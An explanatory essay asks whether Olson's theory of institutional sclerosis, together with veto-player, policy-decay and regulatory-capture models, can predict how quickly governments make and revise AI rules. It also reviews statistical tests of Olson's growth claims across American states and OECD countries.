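# Does institutional sclerosis predict which governments can adapt AI oversight to fast change?

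## Olson's argument that stable societies lose the ability to adapt

AI developers release new systems every few months. A statute commonly takes a year or more to draft, debate and pass, and regulators must then write detailed rules and hire people to enforce them. By the time an AI law takes effect, the technology is therefore likely to have changed, and the law will already need correcting. Some governments may be much less able to make those corrections than others, and it would be useful to know in advance which ones.

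In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that societies with long peace and settled borders slowly accumulate organised interest groups, which make them less able to adapt. This condition is called institutional sclerosis. If Olson was right, and if his argument holds for regulation as well as for economies, then a country's history and existing interest groups should help predict its oversight agility, meaning its ability to make, enforce and correct AI rules in time, however strict or lax those rules are.

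### Why some groups organise and others do not

Olson's argument begins with his earlier book, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which showed that people who share an interest need not act together to further it, even when they are all rational and agree about the goal. Most economists and political scientists had assumed that they would. If a tariff on imported grain passes, for example, every grain farmer gets the higher price, whether or not he paid dues to the organisation that lobbied for it. His own dues would almost certainly not decide the outcome, so he keeps his money. Economists call this free riding. The higher price is what they call a collective good, a benefit that the group cannot withhold from members who did not pay.

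Free riding gets worse as groups grow, and Olson gave a condition under which one member would still gain by paying for a collective good alone. Let V be the good's value to the whole group, C its total cost, and F the fraction of the group's gain that goes to that member. The member gains if F × V > C, or equivalently, if F > C/V. With n equal members, F is 1/n.

Suppose a rule is worth $100 million in total, split equally among the people who benefit from it, and lobbying for it costs $2 million. One person gains by paying the whole cost alone only if their share is more than $2 million, which requires fewer than 50 beneficiaries.

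| Equal members | Gain to each | Position of a member who pays the whole $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20 million | $18 million better off |
| 49 | about $2.04 million | about $41,000 better off |
| 50 | $2 million | no better or worse off |
| 500 | $200,000 | $1.8 million worse off |
| 10 million | $10 | $1,999,990 worse off |

Ten million citizens who each gain $10 have the same total stake as five firms that each gain $20 million, but the firms will probably lobby and the citizens will not.

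A group slightly larger than fifty may still act, though. Among sixty equal firms, none would pay the whole cost, but each stands to gain about $1.67 million, so any two could split the cost and both profit. Olson called groups of this size "intermediate" and thought the outcome indeterminate, since each firm may hold out in the hope that others will pay. Sixty firms might notice if one of them refused to contribute. Olson called a group "latent" when it is too large for members to notice such a refusal, as ten million citizens would be.

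Even a small group provides less of a collective good than would benefit it most, because each member pays for more only until their share of the added benefit equals the added cost. A member who receives a tenth of the benefit stops once another dollar of lobbying brings the group only ten dollars, although the group would gain from continuing until another dollar brought in just one. Inequality helps because a member with a very large share will pay while the rest ride free, which Olson described as the "exploitation" of the great by the small. An industry with one or two dominant firms is therefore easier to mobilise than its number of firms would suggest.

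Large groups such as trade unions, farm lobbies and medical associations do sometimes organise. Olson argued that they do so by offering selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether an individual contributes. A union may make membership a condition of employment, and a professional association may reserve its journal, insurance or certificates for members. Econlib's biography of Olson recounts his example of the Illinois Farm Bureau, which sold farmers cheap car insurance and also lobbied for farm subsidies. On this view, people join for private reasons, and the lobbying is a by-product of the group's other business.

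Established groups find such devices more easily than outsiders do. The unemployed cannot make membership a condition of employment, and people shut out of a closed profession have little to offer or withhold. In *collective action* (2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, Olson concluded that organised action tends to favour those who are already well placed. He also observed that no major country has most of its consumers in an organisation that works mainly for consumers.

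### How groups accumulate and what they do

*The Rise and Decline of Nations* added that large groups can take a long time to organise, because they need able leadership and a favourable moment to work out their selective incentives. Olson's article summarising the book for the magazine *Resources*, *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, gives the example of the young Jimmy Hoffa, later a famous union leader. Hoffa organised warehouse workers on a hot day when a large shipment of ripe strawberries had arrived and had to go out at once. Such moments are rare. *How Rich Countries Die*, Greenspun's (2009) account of the book, reports that Britain's first modern trade union dates from 1851, a century after the Industrial Revolution began.

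Once a group exists, it seldom disappears. Its officers have jobs and influence to protect, and the incentives that brought members in also keep them there. If groups form slowly and almost never dissolve, their number will rise unless violent upheaval destroys them.

Olson thought a growing number of organisations can harm a country because most of them have no reason to work on making it richer. Heckelman explains in *Explaining the rain* that economic growth is a collective good, so a lobby that campaigned for faster growth would bear all the costs of the campaign while its members received only a small share of the benefit. A lobby that wins a tariff or a tax exemption, by contrast, keeps nearly all of the benefit. Olson called this second kind of lobby a distributional coalition, an organised group that seeks a larger share of existing wealth for its members and leaves most of the cost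 to others.

Suppose a group's members earn 1 per cent of national income and bear 1 per cent of any loss the country suffers. They gain from a measure that brings them $1 million as long as it costs the whole country less than $100 million. Olson compared such groups to "wrestlers battling over the contents of a china shop", who break more than they carry off.

If the members instead earn half of national income, the same $1 million is worth having only if the total loss stays below $2 million. Olson called such a group an encompassing organisation. It makes up so much of society that it bears much of the harm its demands cause, and so has reason to moderate them. He needed the idea to explain Sweden, which grew well after 1945 although it had stayed out of the war and kept its lobbies. Almost all of Sweden's unionised manual workers belonged to one large organisation, and the employers'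 organisations were similarly broad.

Gustafsson's (1986) study of Sweden, *Rise and Decline of Nations*, found that strong growth between 1870 and 1970 took place alongside several well-organised distributional coalitions. It also found little support for Olson's claim about broad, or "encompassing", organisations. One country cannot settle the matter, but the objection points to a weakness in Olson's claim. Unless analysts decide beforehand which organisations count as encompassing, they can too easily find that the successful countries had them.

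Olson condensed all this into nine implications, which the blog Thingfinder (2014) lists in full. Four of them carry the argument about adaptation:

- Stable societies with unchanged boundaries accumulate more organisations for collective action over time (implication 2).
- These organisations, on balance, reduce efficiency and total income and make politics more divisive (implication 4).
- Distributional coalitions decide more slowly than the people and firms that belong to them, and have crowded agendas (implication 6).
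- They slow the adoption of new technology and the movement of resources to new uses, and so lower growth (implication 7).

The sixth and seventh implications describe different kinds of delay. A coalition can be slow even when it opposes nothing, because its members may want different things and have to bargain their way to a common position. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) adds that Olson expected cartels to fix prices more often than quantities because firms can watch one another's prices more easily than one another's output. A price that took months to negotiate then tends to stay the same when conditions change. The other kind of delay is deliberate, as groups that benefit from present arrangements defend them. One of Olson's examples was the failing firm that lobbies for a bail-out and so keeps workers and capital where they are no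 longer most useful.

The remaining implications are mostly background. No country will reach a point where all interests are organised and bargain on equal terms (1). Small groups have disproportionate power, though less so over time (3). Encompassing organisations have some incentive to limit the damage they do (5), and successful distributional coalitions become exclusive (8). The ninth is more relevant to oversight. As coalitions accumulate, regulation becomes more complex and government's role grows. Greenspun explains the connection using the example of a tariff code. An ordinary citizen could spot the favours in a three-page code, but nobody can in a thousand-page one, so the groups that asked for the special clauses also benefit from the length. Such a code is presumably harder to revise as well, since every clause has somebody who wants to keep it.

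### Why a break should help and constant upheaval should not

If accumulated interest groups slow a society's adaptation, then destroying or weakening those groups should speed it up. An institutional break is a war, occupation, revolution or new constitution that has this effect. New groups take decades to form, for the reasons given in *The Logic of Collective Action*, and until then the country can move resources and adopt new methods with less obstruction. Olson's main examples were the rapid post-war growth of Germany and Japan and the slow growth of Britain, which had not been conquered.

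Olson predicted that countries which have lost their coalitions should grow relatively quickly "after a free and stable legal order is established" (quoted by Econlib), a condition that summaries sometimes omit. A country that has a coup every few years never establishes such an order because, as Heckelman explains, continual instability creates new opportunities for rent-seeking, the pursuit of income through political favour. On Olson's account, the countries with the best prospects have had a recent upheaval and will stay stable for a long time afterwards.

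This makes forecasting hard, because a forecaster can look up a past upheaval but has to guess whether calm will follow. Greenspun remarks that we know only in hindsight that the Second World War was the last war to sweep through France and Germany in the twentieth century. An investor in 1946 could not have known it.

In the *Resources* article, Olson suggested that a country could weaken its coalitions without a catastrophe by opening its markets to outside competition, or by moving economic policy to a larger jurisdiction, where the old lobbies are too small to have much influence and larger ones take time to form. He cited the German customs union of the nineteenth century and the six founding members of the European Common Market. Rosser, in *The rise and decline of Mancur Olson's view*, points out that Margaret Thatcher's governments broke much of the power of Britain's interest groups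 by ordinary democratic means, just as Olson's book appeared, and that this undercut his central example. If an elected government can break the power of interest groups without an upheaval, the number of years since a country's last upheaval is at best a rough guide to how sclerotic it is now.

### From economic growth to the speed of regulation

Olson set out to explain economic growth. His statistical evidence compared growth rates across American states, and in *The varieties of Eurosclerosis* (1996) he again explained differences in economic performance. He did not set out to predict how quickly a government passes a law or amends an outdated one. Extending his theory to that question requires assumptions he did not have to make.

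Interest groups often slow regulation down, but a group may also want a rule and want it soon. Greenspun recalls that before the deregulation of the 1970s, American regulation of railways, trucking and airlines protected the profits of existing firms and kept new ones out. A coalition that expected AI rules to work the same way would have good reason to push for them quickly. Olson's reasoning does suggest delay where several strong groups want incompatible things, and it suggests whose wishes the eventual rule is likely to reflect.

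A further difficulty is that a society's age matters in Olson's theory because large groups take so long to organise, but the companies that build the most advanced AI systems are few and very large. By the condition F > C/V, each may find it worthwhile to lobby alone, whether its country has had two centuries of unbroken government or twenty years. The general public, which has an interest in sound oversight, is a latent group in both cases. If a society's age makes a difference to AI rules, it should do so mainly through older organisations whose members AI affects, such as professional associations, trade unions and the trade bodies of established industries.

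Switzerland is the clearest example of how a country can be rich and still slow to regulate. It has been stable for centuries, so by Olson's theory it should be poor. His explanation, as Greenspun reports it, was that the Swiss constitution makes new legislation extremely difficult to pass, so lobbies rarely get the special laws they ask for. This plausibly explains how a very old democracy stayed rich, but the same constitution also stops the government from passing or repairing an AI statute quickly. The obstacle in that case is the number of veto players, the political science term for people and bodies whose consent a change requires. A country can have many veto players even if it has very few lobbies.

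## What theories of blocked government predict about AI oversight

Lobbies and veto players can both stop a law, but a lobby must use its members, money and expertise to persuade someone in office to act for it, while a veto player can block a change by refusing consent. For example, an upper house can reject an AI bill that no lobby has noticed, but an association of AI developers that opposes the bill will fail if every legislator ignores it. Commentators who call a government "sclerotic" or "gridlocked" often don't distinguish between the two obstacles. Olson's theory is about lobbies, so forecasts based on counting vetoes need a different theory.

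### How veto players block a change

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) compares all political systems by whose agreement a policy change requires. Scholars had previously compared systems in pairs, presidential with parliamentary or two-party with multi-party, and had reached contradictory conclusions. In Tsebelis's account, the capacity for change falls as more players must agree and as their preferences move apart. Where each body decides by simple majority, it also falls as the members of each body become more united, because a divided chamber offers a reformer several possible majorities.

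In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) counts veto players by starting with the bodies that a constitution names. Greece has one, its parliament, while an American statute needs the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of both chambers override the president. If a stable coalition controls a chamber, each party in it counts separately, so a three-party cabinet has three veto players and a British single-party government has one. Finally, Tsebelis drops any player whose preferences lie between those of the others, since whatever satisfies both extremes will also satisfy the player in the middle. A French president from the parliamentary majority therefore adds nothing to the count. But when François Mitterrand faced a hostile right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority had to pass the same measures through parliament as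 ordinary laws.

Voting rules can also block bills. Sixty of the hundred American senators must agree to end a filibuster, so a major bill usually needs votes from the minority party even when one party holds the presidency and both chambers.

Deadlock can arise when two coalition parties must both agree to any change in AI rules. For example, on a scale of strictness from 0 (no duties) to 10, the present rule might be a 5, the lighter-touch party's ideal a 3 and the stricter party's ideal an 8. If each party prefers policies nearer its ideal, it will accept only those at least as close to that ideal as the present rule. The lighter-touch party will therefore accept only policies from 1 to 5, and the stricter party only policies from 5 to 10. The present rule is the only policy in both ranges, so the winset, the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the present one, is empty.

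Now suppose new technology weakens the rule's practical effect to 1, although no one has amended it. The lighter-touch party is again two points from its ideal and accepts anything from 1 to 5. The stricter party is seven points away and accepts anything from 1 upwards. Both would accept any point between 1 and 5, so they can legislate again. Fast technical change can therefore end a deadlock, although it can also move faster than a government can respond.

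The erosion has to go quite far before this happens. The table assumes that a party consents when a proposal leaves it no worse off.

| Present effect of the rule | Range both parties accept | New rule if the lighter-touch party drafts it | New rule if the stricter party drafts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | no change | no change |
| 4 | none | no change | no change |
| 3 | none | no change | no change |
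| 2 | 2 to 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 to 6 | 3 | 6 |

As the effect slides from 5 to 3, the lighter-touch party gets the weaker rule it wanted without having to vote for it, and it will refuse any repair. Hacker and Pierson, in *Stalemate State*, call this drift, and they argue that gridlock is not neutral because the effects of old laws change while legislators are stuck. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, give an example from AI. American social media platforms at first removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because existing law, presumably written without deepfakes in mind, covered only the copyright complaints.

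Once the effect falls below 3, both parties want a repair, and the right to draft the bill, which Tsebelis calls agenda control, becomes valuable. In parliamentary systems the government holds this right in practice, and in presidential systems the legislature mostly does. If the stricter party holds it, that party does better the further the effect erodes. If the effect reaches 0, it can obtain a 6, which is stricter than the original rule.

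The repair may still come too late. If the effect falls by one point a year and a new law takes two years to pass and come into force, a rule that parliament designs as a 5 will have the effect of a 3 on its first day, and the parties will be deadlocked again.

### When obsolescence hurts everyone

When a policy erodes along a single scale, the change pleases somebody for a while. Other kinds of obsolescence please nobody, and *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (Callander and Martin, 2016) shows that these can break a deadlock at once. In the paper's model, a policy has a position between the parties and also a quality, which every party wants to be high and which can be lost through decay. One of the paper's examples is the arrival of the car, which the traffic rules of American cities were not designed for. People disagreed about how to share the streets, but everyone could see that thousands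 of children were dying and that the law had to change. The new rules favoured drivers over pedestrians, as did the balance of power at the time.

In the model, each party's satisfaction equals the policy's quality minus the square of the policy's distance from the party's ideal. For the two parties above, with the rule at 5 and full quality set at 0, the lighter-touch party's satisfaction starts at −4. If obsolescence lowers the rule's quality by 5, its satisfaction falls to −9, and it will accept a repaired rule as strict as 6, because a full-quality rule three points from its ideal also gives it −9. If the lighter-touch party drafts the repair, it can bring the rule down to about 4.3. A repair passes whichever party drafts it, and over many rounds the policy moves towards the ideal of whoever controls the agenda.

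AI rules can become obsolete in a way that suits one side or in a way that suits neither. Some governments require developers to manage risks if training their model took more than a set amount of computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such thresholds may become less effective because developers can now improve a model's capabilities by using more computing power when it runs. If this change merely frees some firms from their duties, opponents of those duties will be content to leave the law alone. If the threshold also burdens harmless models while missing dangerous ones, both sides have a reason to amend it.

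In Callander and Martin's model, legislators remove decay immediately when they all observe it together. When one policymaker sees it first, the others may reject deals that would have helped them, presumably because they cannot tell how bad the problem is, and the damage accumulates. Legislators still respond quickly to sudden crises. They should therefore pass new law sooner after a spectacular AI accident than when the old law gradually becomes outdated, even if the gradual decline does more harm in the end.

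A deadlocked legislature can also let an agency update the law. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) models legislators who need a supermajority and do not know which way events will push the effect of their law. Suppose it may end up two points stricter or two points looser, with equal probability, and nobody can correct it. If losses grow with the square of the distance between the outcome and a legislator's ideal, the uncertainty adds 4 units to every legislator's expected loss, wherever that ideal lies. An agency with discretion can offset these shifts, so legislators who could never agree on a new statute may all agree to let an agency adjust the old one. In practice, those who control the agenda can exploit the others' fear of these shifts to win concessions, and some of the fluctuation remains. But a country with a blocked legislature might still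 keep its AI rules current through a regulator with broad powers, which a count of veto players alone would not capture.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, Ganghof (2003) questions such counts more generally. Tsebelis's model excludes side payments and gives each policy dimension equal weight, but real parties trade concessions across issues. A party that cares mostly about copyright may give way on safety testing if an AI bill covers both. The reasoning can also be circular, because researchers have to infer what veto players want from the behaviour they are trying to explain. When a powerful British government made concessions on pension reform, for example, one scholar preserved the veto player explanation by dividing the executive into several players. Published indices include anywhere from two to ten types of veto player and rank countries quite differently, so one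 of them will probably correlate with almost any outcome. Political scientists have tested the model on real legislative output, but anyone who applies it to AI should write down the players and their positions before the vote.

### Fukuyama's vetocracy

Political scientist Francis Fukuyama combined lobbies and vetoes in one account of decline. His essay *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013) defines political decay as a particular political process or agency becoming dysfunctional through intellectual rigidity and the growing power of entrenched groups. *Is American Government in Decay*, a City Journal review of his later book on the subject, quotes his explanation that institutions arise to meet certain needs and can "grow rigid and fail to adapt" when circumstances change.

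Fukuyama uses "vetocracy" to describe how polarisation has turned American checks and balances into a system in which an electoral majority finds it extremely difficult to decide anything. He contrasts the American budget process with Britain's, where the Treasury drafts the budget and the House of Commons usually accepts or rejects it in a single vote within a week or two. In the United States, the budget passes through a complex set of congressional committees over several months, and the final version results from innumerable deals with individual members. Courts add further delay. The Port of Oakland began planning in the 1970s to dredge its harbour for larger container ships, but many agencies had to approve the plan, and opponents challenged one version after another in court. The plan was not final until 1994, when its cost was many times the original estimate.

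Fukuyama accepts much of Olson's argument, including that reform will probably need a major shock. He is less sure that interest groups are simply harmful, because lobbyists often know things that legislators do not, and he sees no reliable way to tell a public-spirited association from a selfish one. His main complaint is that organised groups do not represent the population. He also thinks the damage they do depends on a country's political institutions. Strict party discipline makes it pointless to lobby an individual member of most European parliaments, whereas an American committee chair has great power to alter a bill. Two countries with identical lobbies could therefore regulate AI at very different speeds.

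Tsebelis takes preferences as given and counts whose consent a change requires, while Fukuyama wants to explain why one constitution works worse than it used to. Part of Fukuyama's answer is polarisation, which fits easily into Tsebelis's model because it moves the players apart. The rest of his answer fits less easily. He gives a large role to courts, which Tsebelis leaves out of his basic count, and he describes a spiral in which voters distrust government, Congress ties agencies down with detailed mandates, and the agencies' poor performance confirms the distrust. Jennifer Pahlka, a former American technology official, has written about similar rigidity inside the administration. Fukuyama calls the outcome decay, but Tsebelis declines to treat stability as a fault, arguing that people who like the present policy will like whatever protects it.

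### Paralysis and capture

A paralysed government cannot make decisions even when most legislators want action, whereas a captured government makes decisions that serve a narrow group. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation predictably leads to capture, for much the same reason that Olson expected a few firms to out-lobby millions of citizens. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies his argument to AI and adds that capture does not require corruption. Officials may depend on a firm's expertise or hope to work for it later.

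The distinction between paralysis and capture matters because removing vetoes to cure paralysis may make capture easier, since a lobby then has to win over only one party leadership. Either problem could explain why a country has no AI law. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 expert interviews about industry influence. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

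One way to tell paralysis from capture is to look at the bills that industry wants, which should stall along with everything else under paralysis but pass under capture. By this test, Fukuyama's remarks on American finance point to capture. He thought it had been easy to exploit the country's fragmented system of regulators to deregulate in the late 1990s, and much harder to regulate again after the 2008 crisis.

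### Measuring oversight agility

A single date cannot show how readily a government adapts its AI oversight. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats readiness to govern AI as a combination of capacities that one legal instrument cannot supply. At least four measures seem necessary, and a government may do well on one and badly on another.

The time a government takes to make its first binding rule is the easiest measure to find. The clock should start at the same event for every government, such as the public release of a widely used system. If it started at each government's first proposal, one that waited three years to propose anything would look quick. To count as binding, a rule must impose a legal duty backed by a penalty. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares seven countries and the European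 Union, and it separates a rule's legal force from its detail. Singapore can update its guidance more quickly than a legislature can amend a statute, but the guidance carries no penalties. Japan's 2025 AI statute contains no fines for private firms. Ranking governments by the date of their first AI document would make both countries look faster at making binding rules than they are.

The time a government takes to revise a rule is closer to what Olson's theory is about. It should run from the day officials acknowledge a defect to the day the corrected duty applies. A government that only postpones a duty may act very quickly, but the defect remains when the duty takes effect.

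Technical staff and testing ability determine whether officials notice defects. Nagar and Eaves warn that the technical information reaching many governments may be months or years behind the frontier. They cite Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and has a base in Silicon Valley, as one way to close the gap. Useful indicators would be how many staff can test a model themselves and whether developers give them access before release.

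The fourth measure is enforcement, which includes the investigations a regulator opens, the orders and fines it issues, and how long it takes to respond to a breach. Prabhakar and colleagues score institutional capacity, enforceability and adaptability separately, but they use only official documents, so their method cannot show whether anyone enforces the rules.

None of these measures shows whether a rule is any good. A government with one veto player can pass a bad law or repeal a good one within a month. Some economists value multiple veto players because, as Ganghof describes their argument, investors will commit more money if the government cannot easily change the rules afterwards. The same reasoning applies to safety. A developer that expects the next cabinet to abolish a testing requirement has little reason to build a permanent testing team.

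Some rules also need little revision. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, most respondents expected AI to outstrip governments' capacity to regulate it within a decade, but one objected that regulation exists to set out values to which new technologies must conform. A duty to report serious accidents could remain useful through several generations of AI models, while a threshold stated in units of computing power may be outdated within one. This is a good reason to measure how long a government takes to revise a rule only from the point when somebody has identified a defect.

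### Rival predictions

Read most directly, Olson's theory predicts that professional bodies, unions and trade associations will delay AI rules in long-stable countries. But large AI developers can lobby on their own in young and old states alike. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named agenda-setting most often as a channel of industry influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know far more than they do. If the developers' influence dominates, a country's age will be of little use in forecasting its AI rules.

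Threatened professions could push the other way. An April 2026 Econlib essay gives the example of German tax consultants, who earn their living from a complicated tax code. If AI can prepare returns cheaply, the consultants may lobby for a law that makes AI-generated returns invalid until a certified human has reviewed and stamped them. Sclerosis would then produce more AI regulation, perhaps quickly. The essay also describes a case in which AI destroys the consultants' income, and with it the money for lobbying, before they can act. It gives no data on which outcome is more likely.

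Regulatory capture can also produce fast rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology companies which call for regulation often help to shape it so that it entrenches incumbents and suppresses competition. The *Framework for the Private Governance*, however, points out that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulations rather than seeking new barriers against competitors. A rule that favours large firms also does not prove that they wrote it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI models, notes that approval systems can favour larger and older producers without capture, because experienced applicants tend to be approved faster and small firms may be unable to afford the process. Showing capture therefore requires evidence of what the incumbents asked for and when.

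Together, these arguments could explain a government adopting no AI rules, weak rules, many rules, or rules that protect the largest firms. A forecaster who chose among the arguments afterwards could explain any of these outcomes, so each prediction needs to specify an observation that would count against it.

| Source of the prediction | What it implies for AI oversight | Observation that would count against it |
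|---|---|---|
| Old coalitions (Olson) | Long-stable countries with many organised groups are slower to make and revise binding rules | Among countries with similar constitutions, the older ones act just as fast |
| Veto players (Tsebelis) | Governments with several distant veto players are slower to pass and amend statutes | Such governments amend AI statutes as fast as governments with one veto player |
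| Decay that hurts all sides (Callander and Martin) | Legislators repair a rule soon after every veto player sees that it has failed | A rule that all veto players openly call a failure stays in force for years |
| Delegation (Callander and Krehbiel) | Agencies with broad discretion keep rules current while the legislature is stuck | Agencies with broad discretion update their rules no faster than legislatures do |
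| Vetocracy (Fukuyama) | Under one constitution, oversight slows as polarisation and litigation increase | Polarisation and litigation increase, and the speed of rule-making does not fall |
| Fast-organising AI firms | The largest developers get weak or late rules in young and old states alike | Legislatures repeatedly impose costly duties that the largest developers jointly oppose |
| Threatened professions | Countries with strong, old professional bodies restrict AI more in those professions' work | Those countries require human sign-off no more often than others do |
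| Capture by incumbents | Rules that large developers request pass quickly and burden smaller rivals more | Quickly passed rules exempt small firms and fall mainly on large developers that opposed them |

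## Statistical tests of Olson's theory on economic growth

AI rules are too recent for anyone to know whether old coalitions delay them. The prediction that they do derives from Olson's claim about growth, which economists have been testing for more than forty years. If long-stable societies grow as fast as others, there is little reason to expect Olson's mechanism to slow their regulators.

Most of the tests share one design. A researcher collects figures for a set of countries or American states and fits an equation such as

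growth = a + b × S + c × starting income + error

Growth here is the average yearly rise in income over some period. S is a measurable proxy for the strength of coalitions, which nobody can observe directly. For S, researchers have used the years since a country's last upheaval, the age of an American state, the share of workers in unions and the number of interest groups. The estimate of b is the average difference in growth between places that differ by one unit of S but started equally rich. Olson's theory predicts that b is negative. Researchers call an estimate statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so far from zero.

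Olson argues first that stability produces more interest groups, and second that more groups slow growth. Heckelman notes that only a handful of studies have tested the first claim directly. Most studies relate groups to growth, or relate stability to growth without measuring groups. A negative coefficient b for age is therefore consistent with Olson's theory, but also with any other reason old places might grow slowly.

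### The American states

Olson and Kwang Choi compiled their own statistics on American states. Older states had a larger share of their workers in unions, and states with more union members had slower income growth. Older states also had slower growth in both total income and income per head, from 1946 to 1978 and from 1965 to 1978. McLaughlin and Wong, in *The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth* (2024), find this noteworthy because most of the states were already at least a century old when the period began.

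Olson's results for the states depend heavily on how he dated the South. He counted a former Confederate state's age from the end of the Civil War because he thought Reconstruction had rebuilt its institutions. By this count, Georgia, one of the thirteen original states, is younger than Illinois. But the South was also the poorest part of the country in the middle of the twentieth century. Poor regions can often grow fast for a while by importing capital and copying methods that richer regions already use, a process economists call convergence, or catch-up growth. In regressions published in 1987, each state's starting income alone explained most of the differences in growth, and state age explained none.

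That result is weaker evidence against Olson's theory as it applies to countries. American states may have such similar institutions that differences in lobbying barely affect their relative growth. They also trade freely with one another, which Olson argues weakens coalitions in all of them.

In *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in with Age?*, Wallis and Oates (1988) used a large set of state data covering the twentieth century and found no convincing evidence that older states grow more slowly, other things being equal. They also found that younger states tended to have relatively large governments, although Olson expected government to grow as coalitions accumulate.

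Wallis and Oates found support for Olson in only one version of their equation, which assumed that all migration had the causes he described. Suppose income per head rises by 2 per cent a year in two states, but population grows by 2 per cent a year in the younger state and not at all in the older one. Total income then grows by about 4 per cent in the younger state and 2 per cent in the older one. The whole gap counts as evidence for Olson if people left the older state because its unions and licensing boards kept them out of good jobs, but none of it does if they moved for sunshine or cheap land. Wallis and Oates thought it formidably difficult to separate the two kinds of migration.

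Age is at best an indirect measure of lobbying, so the political scientists Virginia Gray and David Lowery measured interest groups directly. In 1988 they published a revised version of Olson's model with more thorough data on the groups in each state, and found effects quite different from those he expected. Paul Brace and Youssef Cohen objected that the revised model misdescribed the causes of state growth by overstating the role of interest group size and leaving out crucial influences. Gray and Lowery defended their model in the same exchange, *How much do interest groups influence state economic growth?* (Brace, Cohen and colleagues, 1989).

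Brace and Cohen's objection is serious for any study of this kind. A state's growth depends on factors such as oil prices and federal defence spending. If states that gain from these factors also have many groups, a researcher who leaves the factors out will credit the groups with the growth. But the objection applies equally to studies that favour Olson, and McLaughlin and Wong cite two of those. Vedder and Gallaway found in 1986 that income per head grew more slowly in older and more unionised states. Crain and Lee found in 1999 that growth was slower where the revenue of business associations made up a larger share of income. McLaughlin and Wong omit Gray and Lowery's study because they consider its measure of group power faulty. Whether the evidence supports Olson seems to depend heavily on which measure of group power a researcher trusts.

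The result can also depend on whether the test allows the effect to change direction. Cole (2014), in *Short- and long-term growth effects of special interest groups*, allowed for this in a study of 48 states from 1975 to 2004, using union membership as the proxy. Membership ranged from 3.8 to 38.7 per cent of employees outside farming. Long-run growth rose with membership up to 15.8 per cent and fell beyond that point. The full effect took about eight years to appear.

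Olson's reasoning suggests the opposite curve, with growth worst at middling levels of union membership, where unions are strong but not yet encompassing, and recovering at higher levels. Cole's data cannot show whether growth recovers, because no American state has come close to Swedish levels of membership. The rise in growth at low levels of membership is harder to reconcile with Olson, because it suggests that moderate organisation helps growth.

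### A test that includes regulation

McLaughlin and Wong's study is the most recent of these tests. It is also the most relevant to oversight, because it measures rules as well as growth. They searched each state's statutes and administrative codes for five expressions ("shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited") and counted every occurrence as one restriction. The average state had about 276,000 restrictions in the early 2020s.

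A simple comparison shows no significant relation between restrictions and growth. McLaughlin and Wong think this comparison is misleading because slow growth may itself lead a state to cut its rules. They therefore use only the variation in restrictions that a state's age predicts, a technique called instrumental variables. They estimate that 10 per cent more restrictions lower a state's yearly growth by 0.37 percentage points, compared with average growth of 2.4 per cent. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.13 to 1.17 points.

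Multiplying their two main estimates gives the link between a state's age and its growth, which is what interested Olson. A state a century older than another, but with the same area and population when it joined the union, had about 46 per cent more restrictions and grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly.

These figures are doubtful estimates of what rules do, because the method is valid only if a state's age affects growth solely through restrictions. Olson's theory implies that age also matters in other ways, since old coalitions fix prices and resist new methods without help from the law. The estimated effect of written rules therefore includes whatever harm the coalitions do by other means.

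The estimated effect is also implausibly large. The least restricted state had 98,015 restrictions and the most restricted had 889,795. If the estimate were right, restrictions alone would make those two states' annual growth rates differ by about 8 percentage points. Actual growth rates in the sample ranged from −1.6 to 5.4 per cent, a spread of 7 points.

Migration is another problem, because McLaughlin and Wong measure total output. That choice is reasonable, since heavy regulation may drive people away, but it counts every move to a young western state as support for Olson's theory, whatever the mover's reasons. To check whether a state's age is just a proxy for its region, they replaced age with longitude, and were reassured when the result was no longer significant. But the estimated effect of restrictions was larger with longitude than with age, and lost significance only because it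 was less precise, so the check can't rule out a regional explanation. The sample is also small, with one or two years of growth for each of 48 states.

These objections apply less to the finding that older states have more restrictions. That finding fits Olson's view that regulation becomes more complex as coalitions accumulate. But it is hard to reconcile with Wallis and Oates's finding that younger states have larger governments, unless younger states spend more even though they have fewer restrictions.

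### Countries and recovery from war

Countries are in principle a better test than American states because their histories and institutions differ far more. In *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth*, Lane and Ersson (1986) examined the members of the OECD, mostly rich market economies, from 1960 to 1983. Their main proxy for institutional sclerosis was Choi's index of how long a country's political structure had survived without a major disaster. Countries with longer unbroken histories grew more slowly, even after Lane and Ersson controlled for income in 1957, and the index mattered more than starting income. The finding held when they added the size of the service sector, in case old countries were simply at a later stage of development. Union membership contributed little once they controlled for starting income.

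This is one of the better results for Olson, but catch-up growth may still explain part of it. Two equally rich countries, for example, might both have incomes that grow by 2 per cent a year in peacetime. War cuts one country's income from 100 to 60, and it takes twenty years to return to its old path. Over those years it grows by 4.6 per cent a year, while the other grows by 2 per cent. They end up equally rich, and the war's only effect on the first country has been two decades of lower income. A regression of growth on upheaval over that period would still show a large benefit from the war.

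Controlling for starting income only partly solves this. A bombed industrial country still has its engineers, skilled workers and knowledge of how to run factories, so it will probably recover faster than an equally poor country that never had them.

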